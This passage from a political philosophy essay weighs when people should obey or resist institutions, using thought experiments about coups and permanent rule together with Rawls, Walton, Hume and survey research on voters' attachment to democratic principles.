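A permanent shared outcome could also be bad enough to reverse the ranking. If a majority banned everything the woman values and nobody could ever repeal the ban, the shared future might be worth 0 to her, less than the 5.4 she expects from an unknown ruler. People tolerate bans today partly because they can campaign to repeal them, so their tolerance is weak evidence that she should accept a permanent one. She would have an alternative to both the ban and a dictator, but only until the ban became permanent. She could campaign early for laws that expire unless people renew them, and she could turn to civil disobedience if the ban violated basic liberties and ordinary politics had failed.

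### Principle or lack of alternatives

The man's refusal to help the officer doesn't reveal his reasons. He may believe that nobody has the right to impose even a good policy by force. He may also think that the coup would fail, that the officer is lying, or that the next officer would reopen the farms.

Rawls holds that people have a duty to obey institutions only if those institutions are reasonably just, but Walton finds no explanation of why the standard shouldn't be higher or lower. Walton suggests that institutions meet the standard if keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing them with others or with none. He likens this to the philosopher David Hume's view that revolutions almost always do more harm than good, though he is less confident of that than Hume was. On Walton's test, people should obey even quite a bad government if every replacement would probably be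 worse, but a fairly good one could lose its claim to obedience if something better became available. AI might make new kinds of government available.

But Walton's test is about justice, so the woman's candidate wouldn't pass it merely by spreading happiness to more galaxies. Walton also quotes Rawls's remarks on the philosopher John Locke, which set a stricter condition. People may have a right to resist an illegitimate and sufficiently unjust regime if they are likely enough to succeed and to replace it with a legitimate one, without great loss of innocent life. The woman's candidate might take power without killing anyone, but his government wouldn't be legitimate on most theories that don't judge rulers purely by results.

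Voters may be less attached to democratic principles than they think. In survey experiments published in 2020, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom had behaved undemocratically. Only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of their party or their favourite policies. But none of the candidates offered permanent dictatorship, and more respondents might have put democratic principles first if one had.

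History is just as hard to interpret. Rawls mentions people who secretly broke laws requiring the return of escaped slaves. They thought slavery was a terrible wrong, yet most of them disobeyed particular laws without trying to install a ruler of their own. They may have held back on principle, but hardly any of them could have taken over the government.

The man could learn more about his reasons by imagining better offers. First, the officer proves that the coup will succeed and that nobody will die. Next, he proves that he will do exactly what he promised. Finally, he offers to rule for only ten years, close the farms and then hold free elections, in which voters could choose to reopen the farms. If the man refuses every offer, he is acting on principle. If he accepts ten years of rule but would refuse a permanent ruler, he objects to permanence more than to dictatorship, and he should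 also object if a majority votes to settle the future of the galaxies permanently.
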